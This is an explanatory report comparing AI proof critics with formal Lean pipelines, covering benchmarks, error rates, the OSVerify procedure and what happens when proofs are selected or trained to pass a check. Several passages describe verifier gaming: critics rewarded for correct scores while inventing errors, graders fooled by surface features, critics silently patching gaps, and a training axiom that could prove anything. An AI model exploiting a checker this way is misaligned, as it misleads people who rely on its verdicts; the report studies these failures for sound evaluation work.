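A critic that stops at the first error in a proof may miss the one that invalidates it. In *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts marked the first fatal error in a proof separately from "recoverable" errors, which a small correction would fix. One example is an AI-written proof that the circle is the shortest of all smooth closed curves around a given area. Step 5 has a slip in a sign convention, but the fatal error comes in step 9. The proof shows that if a shortest curve exists, it is a circle, without ever showing that one exists. Similar reasoning would "prove" that 1 is the largest positive whole number, since every other number $n$ is smaller than $n^2$ and so can't be the largest.

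A flawed proof can also have several serious errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses reports in which referees found 24 errors in 13 flawed proofs of research-level problems.

Step labels, which go back to datasets such as PRM800K (2023), cover the whole proof. But if a proof passes only when every step passes, a longer correct proof is more likely to be wrongly rejected. A critic that wrongly objects to 5% of correct steps, independently of each other, will reject 37% of correct proofs with nine steps. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) tried this rule in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*. They found that it rejected too many correct proofs to be worthwhile, and that judging the whole proof at once was more accurate.

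A rubric assigns points to parts of the expected argument, often for a total of 7, as at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The score can distinguish a nearly complete proof from a hopeless one.

Written objections are the most useful form of critique for a proof's author. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), a language model writes a "bug report" that explains each problem and classifies it as a critical error, such as a false claim, or a gap in the justification.

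### A critique procedure, step by step

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, describe a recent procedure called OSVerify. It separates looking for errors from deciding whether they are real:

1. A model splits the solution into two parts and splits each part again, unless the part is too small. With the full text, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces.
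2. For each piece, a "proposer" receives the problem, the full solution and the piece to concentrate on, and lists possible errors. It has to quote the passage, explain what is wrong and trace the effect on the conclusion.
3. A "validator", normally the same model with different instructions, receives the problem, the solution and a single objection. It labels the objection as not real, minor or substantial.
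4. The validator repeats this 16 times for each objection.
5. The solution's score is the largest number of "substantial" votes that any one objection received. OSVerify rejects the solution if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

The instructions for the proposer and validator handle the three critiques of the $x^2 = xy$ proof well. The validator must restate the exact claim under attack and check that a counterexample satisfies every assumption. The pair $x = -2$, $y = 2$ fails this check, so the validator should label that objection as not real. The pair $x = 0$, $y = 1$ passes and shows that the conclusion is false, so that objection is substantial. The vague critique shouldn't reach the validator, because the proposer must name what remains to be proved whenever it says that something is "not shown".

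Suppose the good objection gets 15 of 16 votes and the bad one gets 1. The score is 15, the higher of the two counts. If the score were the average, it would be 8, and a proposer could rescue a flawed proof by adding silly objections to it.

The threshold determines how readily the system rejects a proof. In one test, Nie and colleagues used 100 correct solutions to other problems to set it. When they limited false rejections to about 5%, an objection needed all 16 votes, so the flawed proof with a score of 15 would have passed. With a limit of 10%, 15 votes were enough.

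The procedure is based on the idea that checking a specific objection is easier than searching a whole proof for one. In a test on research-level problems, the same model was better at telling real objections from bad ones than at telling correct solutions from flawed ones. However, another AI model, GPT-6 Astra, had labelled the objections, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. The procedure also uses a lot of tokens. For 200 olympiad solutions, it used about 187,000 tokens per solution, half of them on the repeated validation.

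Meta-verification, the second check of a critic's objections, can be done with or without an answer key. OSVerify's validator has no answer key, so people can use it on a new proof. Kong and colleagues' meta-verifier only compares the critic's report with experts' annotations. It agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time, but it can't be used on a proof that no expert has annotated. *ScalePRM* (2025) checks step labels without an answer key, using a prompt that tells a model to look for errors the critic missed and for correct steps it marked as wrong.

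Some critics also receive a reference solution or a marking scheme, though an open problem has no reference solution to provide. Kong and colleagues instruct the critic that the reference is not the only valid proof, since it might otherwise reject a good argument that differs from the reference. Mahdavi and colleagues found that adding a correct proof or a rubric improved judgments of proofs only slightly.

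Many critics are general-purpose models given long instructions, but developers also train models specifically as critics. Nie and colleagues trained a validator on 1,687 labeled objections, and Kong and colleagues trained a critic on about 2,000 expert annotations. Training only on verdicts or scores is risky because, as *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) points out, a critic can receive full reward for the right score even if it invents the errors it reports.

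### Combining repeated runs

A critic may find an error on one run and miss it on the next, so most systems run it several times. Kong and colleagues run theirs eight times and accept a proof only if all eight runs accept it. If each run independently has a 30% chance of spotting a subtle error, at least one of the eight will spot it 94% of the time, whereas a majority will do so only 6% of the time. However, the strict rule also rejects more correct proofs. If each run has a 3% chance of rejecting a correct proof, eight runs will reject 22% of correct proofs.

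*Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system for long research proofs, merges duplicate criticisms and rejects a proof for a single concrete fatal error, however many reviews are favourable. This makes sense if the objection comes with a witness, such as a counterexample. For the $x^2 = xy$ proof, $x = 0$, $y = 1$ would still be a counterexample even if ten reviewers had noticed nothing wrong.

Repeated runs of one model aren't really independent, and extra runs can't find an error that the model always misses. Varying the instructions helps. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, searched for prompts that would lead OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. The model found the error in 108 proofs with the strictest prompt, and in all but 3 with at least one of 12 prompts. The researchers had chosen the prompts using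 these same proofs, so the success rate would probably be lower on new ones. For everyday use, where too many objections are also a problem, they run the model 12 times with eight different prompts and accept a proof if the model judges it correct in at least 8 runs.

### What a critic can judge and a kernel can't

A critic reads the argument as the author wrote it. Nie and colleagues gave OSVerify 11 OpenAI preprints and report that it found a nontrivial mistake in each, and that human experts confirmed these mistakes. The main conclusions still held after corrections. A Lean proof of the main theorems could have left all of these mistakes in the papers, as the Navier–Stokes case shows.

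OSVerify's developers also report that it found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed the error. Shurui Liu worked on both the proof and OSVerify, so this was not an independent test.

A critic can take into account what the symbols stand for. Suppose that the equation $x^2 = xy$ comes from a square with side $x$ that has the same area as a rectangle with sides $x$ and $y$. Then $x$ is a length and can't be 0, so dividing by it is fine and the "useful" critique from earlier would be wrong. A good critic would accept the proof even if it never stated "$x \neq 0$", because any reader can fill that gap. But if $x$ is the number of tickets a theatre sold, it could be 0, and the objection stands. In Lean, someone would have to state the right hypothesis in either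 case.

A critic can also check whether a proof answers the question. OSVerify's proposer looks for solutions that don't, such as one that gives only an upper bound when the problem asks for a maximum. A formal statement can have the same defect, as several in miniF2F did, and the kernel will still accept a valid proof of it. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, a critic may also object to the question itself, for instance by giving two incompatible readings that lead to different answers.

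Finally, a critic can explain the mistake. The useful critique of the $x^2 = xy$ proof identifies the claim as false, gives a counterexample and suggests a correct conclusion, all in a few lines. Someone translating the proof into Lean would get stuck on proving `x ≠ 0`. An experienced user would take this as a strong hint, but would still have to work out those three things themselves.

### No fixed standard of rigour

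Every written proof leaves things out, and a critic has to decide which omissions matter. Proof assistants avoid this decision by requiring every step. In natural-language critique, the standard for completeness depends on the critic's instructions, and Nie and colleagues use a different standard for each of their three sets of problems.

A critic can correctly pass or fail the same proof, depending on its instructions. Suppose a proof states a lemma it needs and sketches a sensible way to prove it, but leaves out a difficult part. The instructions for Hard2Verify, a set of olympiad solutions, treat this gap as substantial, so the proof fails. The instructions for FirstProof-Eval, a set of research problems, allow expert sketches, so the gap is minor and the proof passes. For problems from the Putnam competition, the verdict depends on whether a competent reader could easily fill the gap.

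Studies also disagree about whether a proof with small errors counts as correct. OSVerify accepts a proof with only minor errors. Kong and colleagues count a proof as fully correct only if it has no errors, even recoverable ones, so a single sign error can change the label. On proofs that experts had graded out of 7, Mahdavi and colleagues treated a 6 as correct, while Naik and colleagues treated it as incorrect in their main analysis.

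Kong and colleagues examined 95 cases in which GPT-5.5 had rejected a valid proof, and attributed 94 of them to excessive strictness. The model had objected to conventional omissions, equivalent formulations and harmless choices of notation. A critic's verdict is hard to interpret unless readers know what standard the critic applied. It also helps to include the objection, so that readers who use a different standard can decide for themselves.

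### Sensitivity to presentation

Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, says in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that a terrible mathematician would usually also write badly and emphasize the wrong things, "but AI has broken that signal". AI-written proofs always look convincing, he says, whether or not they are right.

The appearance of a proof can mislead language models too. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a grader that sometimes gave high marks to solutions that had all the expected sections and lemmas but whose central claim was false. The grader also tended to treat a fatal gap as a missing explanation and award partial credit.

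Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that grades proofs by surface features alone. It calls a proof incorrect if the problem mentions a triangle. Otherwise, it calls the proof correct only if the text contains three hyphens in a row. On a standard set of graded proofs, the rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It worked because AI models often got geometry wrong, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separated sections with hyphens. A critic trained on such data could learn the same shortcut, which would raise its test scores.

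The wording of the critic's instructions also affects its verdicts. Naik and colleagues compared three prompts from earlier work and found that models rejected many more correct proofs when told to check strictly step by step. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by about 27%. They suggest that a model focused on single steps may miss a later part of the proof that resolves an apparent problem.

### Errors shared with the author

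When similar AI models write and criticize a proof, the critic may overlook the same errors as the writer. The grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* uses OpenAI's o3. Its error rate was highest, at 29%, on proofs that o3 had written, compared with 23% and 17% on the other two groups of proofs. Shared blind spots could explain this difference, but o3's proofs may also have been harder to grade.

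Naik and colleagues found two common patterns in how critics accept flawed proofs. In one, the critic repeats the faulty reasoning and approves it. For example, it might check step 2 of the $x^2 = xy$ proof by dividing both sides by $x$ and finding that the result matches. In the other, the critic detects a gap, makes up an argument to fill it and accepts the proof without mentioning the repair. A helpful Lean translator can repair a proof in the same way, but the kernel checks that repair.

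One of their prompts uses this second habit by telling the model to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. To repair the $x^2 = xy$ proof, the model would have to add the hypothesis that $x$ isn't 0 or weaken the conclusion, and either change would reveal the mistake.

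## False acceptance and false rejection rates

A critic's error rates are hard to compare with those of a formal pipeline that translates a theorem into Lean and searches for any proof the kernel accepts. The critic checks the written proof, while the pipeline checks whether the theorem can be proved at all.

Formal checking pipelines can abstain instead of accepting or rejecting a proof. Their reported false rejection rate is very high if abstentions count as rejections and close to zero if abstentions are excluded.

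### Where formal errors come from

Lean's acceptance can mislead because of an altered statement, a substituted proof or a kernel bug. Whether such an acceptance counts as false depends on what the user wants to check. For example, Lean accepted GPT-6 Astra's repaired version of the faulty proof about the cubic polynomial, which is a false acceptance if the user wanted to check the written proof, but not if they only wanted to check the theorem.

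| Source of the acceptance | False acceptance of the theorem? | False acceptance of the written proof? |
|---|---|---|
| The Lean statement differs from the intended one and has a proof | If the intended theorem is false | If the written proof is wrong |
| The Lean proof differs from the written one | No | If the written proof is wrong |
| The kernel accepts an invalid proof | If the theorem is false | If the written proof is wrong |

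Kernel flaws are the least common of these problems in proofs not designed to deceive. Altered statements are much more common, even after AI judges have screened the translations. About 4% of the translations that Zhang and colleagues' judges accepted were unfaithful. Substituted proofs are more common still. The translators that Gui and colleagues tested repaired most of the flaws planted in written proofs.

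Most benchmarks can't reveal false acceptances, because nearly all their theorems are true. If a translator weakens a true theorem and a prover proves the weaker version, the verdict "true" is correct by luck. To measure the problem, researchers have to include false theorems or count how many of the accepted Lean statements differ in meaning from the originals.

A pipeline can falsely reject a true theorem only by accepting a proof of its negation, which can happen in two ways. The translator may turn the theorem into a false statement, such as $n - 1 + 1 = n$ for Lean's natural numbers, which a prover then disproves. A kernel bug could also let through an invalid disproof, as in the Collatz case.

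When a correct written proof is falsely rejected after formal checking, the most likely cause is a misread error message. A user may take Lean's error at some step to mean that the step is wrong, when the error arose because the translator misstated the step in Lean or missed the right lemma.

### A thousand arguments

Suppose 600 of 1,000 arguments are correct, and a critic misjudges 10% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. It accepts 540 correct arguments and 40 wrong ones, so 93% of the arguments it accepts are correct. A formal pipeline proves 40% of the correct arguments and wrongly passes 2% of the wrong ones. It accepts 240 correct arguments and 8 wrong ones, so 97% of the arguments it accepts are correct, but it leaves 360 correct arguments without a verdict.

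The critic also rejects 420 arguments, 60 of them wrongly. The pipeline gives no verdict on 752 arguments, of which 48% are correct. Before the pipeline ran, an argument had a 60% chance of being correct, so the lack of a verdict is only weak evidence against it.

These percentages depend heavily on how many arguments are correct to begin with. The table keeps the error rates the same and changes only that number.

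| Correct arguments in 1,000 | Critic's acceptances that are right | Pipeline's acceptances that are right | Critic's rejections that are right | Correct arguments the pipeline leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 98.8% | 99.4% | 50% | 540 |
| 600 | 93% | 97% | 86% | 360 |
| 200 | 69% | 83% | 97% | 120 |
| 50 | 32% | 51% | 99% | 30 |

Half of the critic's rejections are mistakes when 900 arguments are correct, as are most of its acceptances when only 50 are correct. The pipeline does better than the critic in the second case, but little more than half of the arguments it accepts are correct.

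There is a simple rule behind the two acceptance columns. An acceptance multiplies the odds that an argument is correct by

$$\frac{\text{share of correct arguments accepted}}{\text{share of wrong arguments accepted}}.$$

This factor, the acceptance rate for correct arguments divided by the rate for wrong ones, is 0.9/0.1 = 9 for the critic and 0.4/0.02 = 20 for the pipeline. With 600 correct arguments and 400 wrong ones, the odds that an argument is correct start at 3 to 2. Acceptance by the critic raises them to 13.5 to 1, and acceptance by the pipeline raises them to 30 to 1. The pipeline's advantage depends on its accepting only 2% of wrong arguments. If it accepted 4.4%, its factor would also be about 9, and its acceptances would be about as reliable as the critic's. This could happen even with a perfect kernel, because mistranslated statements alone could account for the 4.4%.

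The example so far does not distinguish between a wrong proof and a false theorem. Suppose that 300 of the 400 wrong arguments are bad proofs of true theorems, and that the pipeline looks for any proof of the theorem. It then proves 40% of the 900 true theorems, whether or not the written proof is right, and passes 2% of the 100 false ones.

| | Right about the written proof | Right about the theorem |
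|---|---|---|
| Critic's 580 acceptances | 540 (93%) | 570 (98%) |
| Pipeline's 362 acceptances | 240 (66%) | 360 (99%) |

The pipeline is now slightly better than the critic at judging theorems and much worse at judging proofs. The critic's rejections are also a poor guide to whether a theorem is false, because 330 of the 420 arguments it rejects have a true conclusion.

### Critics against expert graders

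In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) report both error rates for many critics. They gave 80 recent competition problems to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 and kept 200 of the solutions. Annotators, most of them with graduate degrees, marked each of the 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect, and reviewers went over every solution three more times. Marking a solution took 90 minutes on average.

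A step that relied on an earlier mistake counted as incorrect, and a solution counted as correct only if every step was. By this standard, 42 solutions were correct and 158 were flawed. Each critic also labelled the steps, and its verdict on a solution was "correct" only if it had labelled every step correct.

| Critic | Flawed solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected | Acceptances that are right | Incorrect steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
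|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.3% | 14.3% | 78% | 21.3% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.5% | 19.0% | 69% | 21.4% | 11.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.3% | 11.9% | 54% | 38.3% | 5.5% |
| o3 | 24.1% | 9.5% | 50% | 37.7% | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.1% | 2.4% | 39% | 56.3% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.7% | 2.4% | 25% | 85.9% | 1.8% |

The weaker critics rarely rejected a correct solution, but only because they rejected few solutions at all. GPT-4.1 accepted four fifths of the flawed solutions. A solution it accepted had a 25% chance of being correct, compared with 21% for a solution picked at random. GPT-5 did far better, but more than a fifth of the solutions it accepted were still wrong, because few of the solutions it was given were correct. Its false rejection rate is uncertain because it is based on only 42 correct solutions, of which GPT-5 rejected 6. That result is compatible with a true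 rate anywhere from about 7% to 28%.

GPT-5 accepted 21% of the incorrect steps but only 6% of the flawed solutions. A critic rejects a solution if it objects to any step, and a flawed solution usually contains several incorrect steps because errors carry forward. If GPT-5's wrong objections had been spread randomly across correct steps, it would have rejected about 40% of correct solutions of average length, but it rejected 14%. Many of its wrong objections must have been to correct steps in flawed solutions, perhaps because it detected an error but placed it too early.

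GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but the first step it objected to was the first incorrect step in only 107 of them. More than a quarter of its correct rejections therefore misplaced the first error. This matters to an author who wants to repair a solution, though not to someone who only wants to know whether to trust it.

Pandit and colleagues examined the mistakes of one open model, Seed-OSS-36B, and found that it tended to accept claims with too little support. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general identity but proved it only at a single point, and Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without comment. Giving a critic more time to reason helped, but taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick runs of gpt-oss-20b hardly helped.

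### Accuracy without the two rates

Other studies report a single score, which can hide whether a critic's mistakes are false acceptances or false rejections. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected 5,062 AI-written proofs of competition problems. Thirteen judges, all former contestants at or near the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, marked the proofs as correct or incorrect. Dekoninck and colleagues then tested critics on 292 of these proofs, 36% of which were correct.

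GPT-5 agreed with the judges on 89.3% of the proofs in a single run, and on 90.8% with a majority vote over five runs. In single runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 85.4%, o3 83.1% and GPT-4.1 61.4%. A critic that rejected every proof would have scored 64%, which is higher than GPT-4.1's score.

GPT-5 disagreed with the judges about roughly 31 proofs. If it had wrongly accepted all of them, its false acceptance rate would be 17% and its false rejection rate zero; if it had wrongly rejected them all, those rates would be zero and 30%. Its accuracy would be 89.3% in both cases, though a journal and a maths teacher might view the two critics very differently.

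The score also depends on the kind of mathematics and on which model wrote the proof. On 560 solutions to problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 83.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 70.9%. When Dekoninck and colleagues had four models judge their own and each other's proofs, three were least accurate on their own. The gap was largest for o3, which was 77% accurate on its own proofs and 85% to 88% accurate on those of the other three.

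Grades out of 7 are harder to predict than a pass or fail. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) introduced IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 AI-written solutions to olympiad-style problems, graded by human experts. The critic sees only the problem and the solution, and must grade the solution as "correct" (7 points), "almost" (4 to 6), "partial" (1 to 3) or "incorrect" (0). The categories are about equally common, so guessing would score 25%. The best of five models, o3, scored 54%.

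Luong and colleagues also built ProofAutoGrader, a grader whose results look much better. Across 14 AI models, its average grade for each model correlated with the human average at 0.96 on easier problems and 0.93 on harder ones, with the help of a reference solution and grading guidelines. But averages can hide individual mistakes, since a grader that gives half of the solutions one point too many and the other half one point too few still gets the average right. The high correlation makes ProofAutoGrader useful for ranking models, but Luong and colleagues recommend that people still check individual grades.

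*Hyperagents* (2026) reports that ProofAutoGrader recognized 92% of the solutions that experts had graded "correct", but also called 98 "almost" solutions correct. After an AI system rewrote the grader, this number fell to 70, but the grader also recognized 6% fewer of the correct solutions. The 98 are false acceptances if a proof has to be flawless to pass, but not if small slips are acceptable.

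### Results from 2026

All the critics in these 2025 tests have successors, and progress was fast even within that year. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 accepted about a quarter as many flawed solutions as o3, which had come out a few months earlier. The 54% on IMO-GradingBench was o3's score, so it is probably well below what a good critic can do now. The results for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 are mainly of historical interest.

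However, newer critics also have to check newer proofs, and models that write better proofs make errors that are harder to find. In the Hard2Verify experiments, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors most easily in the solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three at writing proofs. A critic's false acceptance rate may therefore be higher on proofs from late 2026 than on proofs from 2025.

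A study from October 2026 gives some reason for caution. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, started from correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in them, such as a lemma applied without justification. Each error matched a deduction in a marking scheme from MathArena, a project that tests AI models on recent competition problems. This produced 48 solutions, which two experts graded from 0 to 7. To compare the graders, they used quadratic weighted kappa,

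$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}.$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of solutions that received grade $i$ from one grader and $j$ from the other, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if the two graders' grades were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives about 0. Because the differences between grades are squared, one four-point disagreement counts as much as sixteen one-point disagreements.

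The two experts reached 0.76. With a reference solution and the marking scheme, every model scored below 0.70 when it graded in the ordinary way, even with a majority vote over 16 runs. Without these aids, no model scored above 0.53. The 0.53 figure is more relevant to research, where nobody has a reference solution.

Ospanov and colleagues also tried a new procedure called MABGrader. A model first writes an argument for each possible grade from 0 to 7. It then scores how fair each grade is, returning most often to grades that look promising or that it has examined least. The table compares this with a majority vote using the instructions from ProofGrader, a grader from *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. "Bias" is the average number of points by which the model's grade exceeds the experts'.

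| Model | ProofGrader: κ | ProofGrader: bias | MABGrader: κ | MABGrader: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | −0.71 | 0.66 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.46 | +1.33 | 0.63 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | +1.89 | 0.57 | −0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | +2.21 | 0.35 | +0.20 |

Three of the four models graded too generously when using the ProofGrader instructions, which would lead to false acceptances at most pass marks. With MABGrader, Qwen went from almost two points too generous to one point too strict. A false acceptance rate therefore depends on both the model and the grading procedure, and may not apply if the procedure changes.

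None of the four is among the strongest models of late 2026, and 48 solutions to six problems is a small sample. Some recent critics seem to err in the opposite direction. When GPT-5.5 rejected valid proofs in Kong and colleagues' tests, it was nearly always because it was too strict.

### Mistakes in the expert labels

All of these rates treat the experts' labels as correct, but experts make mistakes too. Dekoninck and colleagues had a second judge mark about 10% of their proofs, and the two judges agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge independently makes a mistake with probability $p$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

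$$(1-p)^2 + p^2 = 0.904,$$

which gives $p \approx 5\%$. Labels this good can still distort a critic's score. Suppose that 360 of 1,000 proofs are really correct and that the labels are wrong 5% of the time in both directions. The judges will then label 374 proofs as correct, including 32 that are flawed. A perfect critic would reject those 32 and appear to have a false rejection rate of 8.6%. It would also appear to accept 2.9% of the flawed proofs.

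If GPT-5's mistakes are unrelated to the judges' mistakes, its 89.3% agreement corresponds to a true accuracy of about 94%, close to a single judge's 95%. That supports Dekoninck and colleagues' claim that the best critics judge these proofs about as well as people do. But their calculation assumes independent mistakes, which is questionable. They found that most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. If an error is subtle enough, both judges will overlook it, and their agreement will look like evidence that the proof is correct. The labels' real error rate is then higher than 5%, and a critic that finds such an error scores lower for it.

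Human graders can also reject a correct proof. In *IMProofBench* (2025), several mathematicians independently graded the answers to 43 research-level questions on a scale from 0 to 3. Pairs of graders gave the same grade 56% of the time and were within one point 90% of the time. In some disagreements, the AI system had cited a real theorem that applied to the problem, and the second grader marked the solution wrong because they didn't know the theorem. This problem is probably worse in more specialized mathematics, where people also most want help from a critic.

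Planting errors avoids part of the difficulty. Ospanov and colleagues knew that each altered solution contained an error and where it was, although their two experts gave exactly the same grade only 58% of the time. Pandit and colleagues chose natural mistakes because planted ones may not resemble those that AI systems make on their own. No test can fully combine both advantages, so a critic's rates are more convincing if they hold on both kinds of test.

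### Both methods on the same arguments

A fair comparison would require experts to label each theorem and each written proof separately. A critic and a formal pipeline would then judge the same arguments, with abstentions counted as a separate outcome. Two studies meet some of these requirements.

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, apply a Lean check and a natural-language check to every step of the same solutions. For the Lean check, a language model turns a step into a small theorem and another model tries to prove it. One solution starts from a number $n$ that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7, and replaces $(n+2)(n+4)(n+6)$ with $4 \cdot 6 \cdot 1$. The Lean theorem states that these two products leave the same remainder. The check has four possible outcomes:

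- The step needs no check, for example because it only repeats the question.
- The system couldn't translate the step.
- Lean accepted a proof of the step.
- The system translated the step but couldn't prove it.

Liu and colleagues don't treat the last outcome, a failure to find a proof, as a rejection, because the step may be wrong, the translation may be wrong, or the prover may have stopped too early. Existing provers could prove more than 80% of the translated steps in a few attempts, which leaves a substantial share unproved. Liu and colleagues therefore train a small neural network to turn the whole sequence of outcomes into a score.

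The natural-language check comes from a process reward model, a type of critic that scores each step. Many such models, including the kind in *Safe*, estimate whether a step is likely to lead to the right final answer, not whether it is justified. A true but pointless step could therefore get a low score even if it has a Lean proof, and a lucky guess could get a high score without one. Liu and colleagues report that combining the two scores improved performance significantly. This suggests that the checks provide different information, but it doesn't show how often either one accepts a false step.

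The Open Proof Corpus compared written and formal proofs on 114 Putnam problems in 2025. Human judges found that almost 83% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's written proofs were correct, while the best formal model in the comparison, Goedel-Prover-V2, found Lean proofs for fewer than 19% of the same problems. This wasn't a test of checking, because each model wrote its own proofs, and Seed-Prover had already reached 50% on the full set of Putnam problems with a more elaborate method. The gap still illustrates how often a formal pipeline in 2025 could abstain on problems whose solutions a person could read and approve.

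In *Formally Verified AI Co-Reasoning*, Mehta, Lu and colleagues describe LeanTutor, a formal pipeline that splits a student's proof into claims, turns each claim into a Lean lemma and tries to prove it. They used it to grade 50 real student answers to one university homework problem and compared the results with human grades on a seven-item rubric. The two agreed 57.1% of the time.

Part of the problem was that it gave too much credit, because the prover can fill in an argument that the student skipped. Mehta and colleagues added a detector that withholds credit when the Lean proof of one claim covers two or more rubric items, which reduced the excess credit and raised agreement to 62.1%. Every lemma involved had a valid Lean proof with or without the detector, so none of the improvement came from better formal checking.

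## What happens when proofs are selected or trained to pass the check

The error rates so far describe ordinary proofs that nobody had selected for passing a check. But many AI systems write hundreds of attempts at a problem and keep one that passes, or are trained to write proofs that pass. Both methods favour correct proofs, but also wrong proofs that the check accepts.

### A hundred attempts at one problem

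Suppose an AI system can't solve a problem, so all its attempts are wrong, and a critic accepts each wrong attempt with probability $a$. If the attempts are independent, the critic rejects all $n$ of them with probability $(1-a)^n$. The probability that it accepts at least one is therefore

$$1-(1-a)^n.$$

For $a = 0.02$ and $n = 100$, a user who sees only the accepted attempt gets a wrong proof 87% of the time, compared with 2% for a single attempt, even though the critic is as accurate on each proof as before.

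| Attempts | $a$ = 2% | $a$ = 0.1% | $a$ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 18% | 1% | 0 |
| 100 | 87% | 9.5% | 0 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 0 |

If some attempts are correct, the critic's acceptances are less reliable on harder problems, where fewer attempts are correct. For example, if the critic accepts 90% of correct proofs and 2% of wrong ones, and one attempt in 1,000 is correct, only about 4% of the accepted proofs are correct.

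Real attempts aren't independent, and this can lower the risk. For example, one problem in 50 might have a tempting wrong argument that every attempt uses and the critic always accepts, while the critic rejects everything on the other 49. The critic still accepts 2% of attempts on average, but making a hundred attempts at a problem is no riskier than making one.

Correlation between runs of the critic has the opposite effect. If a proof has to pass two runs that err independently, $a$ falls to 0.02², or 0.0004, and the risk over a hundred attempts falls from 87% to 4%, but the risk stays at 87% if both runs miss the same errors. Mahdavi and colleagues had a critic pick the best of eight proofs and found that extra judgments of each proof stopped helping after about 20 to 30. By then the random differences between runs had presumably averaged out, leaving the mistakes that most runs of the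 critic share.

A judge's average error rate can also mislead. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which studies how to divide computing time between writing and checking answers, found that a judge's accuracy varies with task difficulty. Forecasts that ignored this overstated the gain on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, about twofold. The paper concludes that developers must remeasure a judge's error rates whenever a different model writes the answers.

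### Why a fixed formal statement is different

If a formal statement is false and the kernel is sound, $a$ is 0 however many attempts a system makes. Kernel bugs make the real value slightly higher, and the Collatz "disproof" shows that a search can find such bugs.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof relied on Lean to reject invalid proofs at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Several of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so another model guessed hundreds of candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones and then tried to prove the rest. A critic that wrongly accepts 2% of wrong candidates would have passed about six out of 300. With Lean, a wrong candidate wastes time but can't be proved, as long as the rest of the formal statement is correct.

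Formal checking no longer protects against false claims if the system can vary the formal statement as well as the proof. Suppose each attempt starts with a new translation of a false claim, and 2% of the translations are provable and get past the judge. A hundred attempts then have an 87% chance of producing at least one accepted "proof", even with a perfect kernel.

The same effect can influence translation scores. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), about a Lean system from the Chinese company Meituan, reports a perfect score for translating the statements in the test half of miniF2F. A problem counts as a success if at least one of eight translations compiles and passes a language model's check, and the developers used the same two checks to select training data. Zhang and colleagues' judges accepted about 9% of unfaithful translations. At that rate, a system that mistranslates a problem all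 eight times would still pass about 53% of the time.

### Training on Lean's verdicts

In reinforcement learning, a system tries many actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to make well-rewarded actions more likely. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way. AlphaProof's actions are Lean tactics, and each one lowers the reward by one point, which favours short proofs.

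Training needs far more Lean problems than people have written. A language model therefore translated about a million problems into Lean, often in many different ways, which produced about 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof then went through this cycle:

1. A scheduler picks a statement and decides at random whether AlphaProof should prove or disprove it.
2. AlphaProof searches for a sequence of tactics that does so.
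3. The search ends when Lean accepts a result or the time runs out.
4. AlphaProof learns from the successes. The developers discard the failures.

The translator made many mistakes, and even its final version correctly translated only 60% of 50 IMO problems and 64% of 50 Putnam problems on the first try. But a mistranslated statement is still a definite mathematical claim, and Lean can still correctly check a proof or disproof of it. For example, if the translator produces the false claim that $n - 1 + 1 = n$ for every natural number, AlphaProof can disprove it and learn something useful about subtraction in Lean. The mistake would matter only if someone treated the result as an answer to the original problem.

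A separate run of Lean checked every finished proof and confirmed that it used only the three standard axioms. This was necessary because the training software contains private axioms for its own bookkeeping, including one that turns a disproof of a claim into a proof of it. A system that learned to use that axiom could prove anything, but the final check would reject the proof.

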